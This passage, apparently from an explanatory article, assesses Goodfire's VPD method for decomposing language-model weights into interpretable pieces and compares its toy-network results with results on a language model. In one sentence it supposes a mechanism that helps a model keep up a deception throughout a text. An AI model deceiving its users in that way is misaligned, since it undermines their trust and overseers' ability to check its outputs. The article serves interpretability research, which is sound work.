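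Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". It works with a key piece for the word "it", but the pair also connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The model may have such a crude detector, or VPD's description of a better detector may be inaccurate. On a toy network, we could check which is true because we know the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the layer may be too early, or the model too small, for a cleaner detector.

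They also edited the model by hand. In the MLP of the third layer, they found a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but barely active when the same character is used for something else. They replaced its writing direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked without any training.

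For comparison, the researchers also adapted the model in a standard way, by training low-rank additions to the same matrix. With 10 training examples, for the same success at predicting "o", these additions disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces.

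Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges the performance gap but argues that such edits show that VPD finds "real computational machinery". The experiment supports this for only half of the piece, because the edit kept the direction the piece reads from and discarded the direction it writes to. The edit's success shows that the reading direction picks out emoticons, but not whether VPD had correctly identified what the piece originally contributed to the output.

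### The toy findings beside the language-model results

Researchers also have to group pieces and choose settings differently on a language model. On toy networks, they could group the pieces by eye because they knew the mechanisms. The VPD paper's automatic procedure produced some sensible groups, such as one that joins pieces from two attention layers, all related to opening angle brackets. But Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because individual pieces were usually interpretable on their own. Grouping also barely improved agreement between runs, which was 0.32 for groups.

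They list six settings that usually need adjusting on a new model. The strength of the importance penalty, the learning rate and the learning rate of the adversarial search need the most tuning. To guide the tuning, they recommend watching the damage from the adversarial search and the number of pieces in use per position. Improving one tends to worsen the other, since a stronger penalty leaves fewer pieces in use but makes reconstruction worse. On a toy network, we can use the known number of mechanisms to decide how strong the penalty should be.

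| Finding on toy networks | Result on the language model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SPD finds mechanisms in superposition | No known mechanisms to compare with; fewer pieces than dimensions in every matrix of the second layer | Untested |
| Spare pieces stay unused | The number in use stays flat while capacity grows eightfold | Held |
| Different seeds give the same columns | The average best match between whole subcomponents is 0.28 | Weakened |
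| Researchers can group the pieces into mechanisms | An automatic procedure exists, but it misses links between positions and nobody can check its groups | Weakened |
| The same settings work with and without an added identity matrix | Six settings usually need adjusting, without a known answer as a guide | Weakened |
| The output survives any ablation of unneeded pieces | Moderate damage after 20 steps of search, complete failure after 160 | Failed |

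The last row needs a qualification, because harmless noise could make even a correct decomposition fail an unlimited search. We can't say how much of the damage comes from such noise. But VPD's pieces clearly break the strict rule that the pentagon's columns satisfy on inputs with one active feature.

### Should success on toys count for anything?

Tests on toy networks are useful mainly when a method fails them. If a method cannot find five columns in a two-row matrix, there is little reason to trust its results on a matrix with thousands of rows. The Local Interaction Basis, for example, found no purer directions than PCA on modular addition, and later gave a negative result on GPT-2 small. From the language model alone, the researchers could not have told whether the method had failed or the model had no clearer directions to find.

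A method can also fail because the test is wrong, as the compressed computation network shows, so this argument depends on having identified the toy model's mechanisms correctly. Toy networks also let researchers work out why a method should behave in a certain way, and they can use that explanation to make predictions about larger models. For example, reasoning about simple linear maps led to the prediction that parameter decomposition would not split its pieces without limit, and the prediction held on a network whose true mechanisms nobody knew.

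Success on toy models is weaker evidence, since random masks were enough for many toy models, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that they were not enough for language models. The inputs help explain this difference. Features in the toy model of superposition are independent and rarely active, whereas features in text tend to occur together. For example, a princess is also a woman, a royal and probably a character in a story. This makes it harder to tell features apart by when they occur.

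The same pattern appears in an intermediate case. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on the SimpleStories dataset and found its pieces and circuits cleaner than those of the larger model. This model was smaller and its training text less varied, so we cannot tell which difference explains the cleaner results.

More fundamentally, language models may not consist of separable mechanisms. Toy networks do, because someone designed the task that way. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise nobody could decompose it. They also note that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The 205 pieces per position are some evidence that the model's computation is sparse, but keeping only the important pieces reduces the model's performance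 to the level it had reached after about a tenth of its training. The lost performance might come from sparse structure that VPD failed to find, or from computation that isn't sparse.

Even if separate mechanisms exist, the important ones may be in use most of the time, whereas VPD depends on each piece being unneeded at many positions. A mechanism that steers a story towards a happy ending, or that helps a model keep up a deception, might be active throughout a text. The previous-token pair shows that VPD can find pieces that are almost always in use, but telling two such mechanisms apart is harder.

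A small calculation shows when it should be possible. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one mechanisms and the model needs each on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently of the other. If VPD finds them, the average number of important pieces is $2f$. If it instead returns two pieces that each mix both mechanisms, the model needs both pieces whenever either mechanism is in use, and the average is

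$$2\,\big(1 - (1-f)^2\big) = 4f - 2f^2.$$

| Share of tokens on which the model needs each mechanism | Correct pieces | Mixed pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The correct answer has the lower importance penalty unless the model needs both mechanisms on every token. But its advantage shrinks as the mechanisms become more common, and training might not find the correct answer. A toy network with two frequent mechanisms would be a simple test of this, since we could compare VPD's results with the known mechanisms to see at what frequency it starts to mix them.

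The size of language models creates further difficulties. On the toy networks, SPD's importance predictors were tiny, and each took a single number as input. VPD's predictor is a transformer that takes as input all the activations entering the model's decomposed matrices, across the whole text. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model has. A predictor this large can itself compute what the text requires, so it is more important that VPD tests the predictions by ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that larger models will need better predictors.

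Yan and colleagues had to modify VPD before they could use it in their comparison. Goodfire plans to scale VPD to larger models and expects this to require revising the method.
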